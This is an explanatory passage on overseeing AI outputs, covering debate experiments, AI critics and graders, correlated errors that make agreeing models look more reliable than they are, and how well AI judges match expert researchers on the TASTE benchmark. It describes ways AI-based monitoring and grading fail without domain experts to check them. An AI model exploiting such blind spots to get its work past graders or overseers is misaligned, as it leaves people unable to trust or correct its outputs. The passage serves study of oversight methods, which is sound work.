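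Neither experiment compared judges with different levels of domain knowledge. Rahman and colleagues grouped people by their views on COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues by whether they started with a true or false belief about the topic. A person can believe that masks work without knowing anything about how aerosols spread. The closest evidence is that people who were less confident beforehand gained about 4 points more from Carro and colleagues' debates, but this difference could be due to chance.

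### Critics and graders

A full debate takes a while to read. A quicker option is an AI critic, which lists the faults it finds in another system's answer for a person to consider. An AI grader judges the answer in the person's place, so the person may never see it.

Suppose an AI critic performs as well as the expert in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs. A person now has only the 88 flagged outputs to examine, but without domain knowledge they still can't tell which 40 are wrong. If they reject everything the critic flags and accept everything else, the critic has made every decision. The person now has to decide whether to trust the critic's outputs instead of the first system's.

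The second system also has to be capable enough to help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges who see a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A novice can't easily tell whether a particular critic is better in this way, for the same reason that the novices in the insect experiment couldn't estimate their classifier's accuracy.

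AI models have not been dependable judges of debates either. When Carro and colleagues tested models without instructing them to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### When two models make the same mistakes

Agreement between two AI systems, like agreement between two people identifying the same iNaturalist record, is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each gets 50 wrong, and a user treats any disagreement as a warning.

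| | Unrelated errors | 30 errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions on which they agree** | about 905 | 960 |
| **Wrong answers that cause a disagreement** | about 47 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| **Share of agreed answers that are wrong** | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The pair with shared errors agrees more often, but the answers it agrees on are about ten times as likely to be wrong. A user who doesn't know the subject sees only the agreement, so this pair looks more reassuring to them.

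Real models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models that are individually accurate, and between models that share a developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. Choosing the two best systems available may therefore be a poor way to get independent opinions.

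Using a different type of grader doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI grader, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. This could be due to similar training, an overly literal reading of the criteria, or disagreement among the people whose scores counted as correct.

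Adding more graders brings diminishing returns. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts *n* judges with an average correlation of *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

equivalent independent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

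For ten judges this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the figure Hossain and colleagues report. With the same correlation, 100 judges would be worth about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of judges would be worth more than 4.8.

Carro and colleagues saw something similar when they put AI judges on panels. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its accuracy. When all the judges were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% if they had to discuss the question until they agreed. On seven-member panels that mixed several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those panels also gave each judge a different invented background, so it isn't clear that the mix of models caused the improvement.

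Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. This takes much less work than having a specialist check every output, but someone still needs the domain knowledge to supply the right answers to the examples.

### How well do AI graders match experts?

For some work, even specialists struggle to agree on the right answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Nobody can look up which proposal is better, so it used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard.

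Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement was 68% among strongly held preferences. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference on these 77% of the time.

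The best AI model in the August 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to 50% despite excelling at other kinds of work. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one stuck to it.

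The comparison somewhat favours the researchers, because Baig and colleagues deliberately kept the cases on which people were most likely to agree. It also measures agreement, not whether the preferred research would have turned out better. An AI grader that always matched the researchers would repeat any of their shared mistakes, and someone outside the field would have no way to notice.
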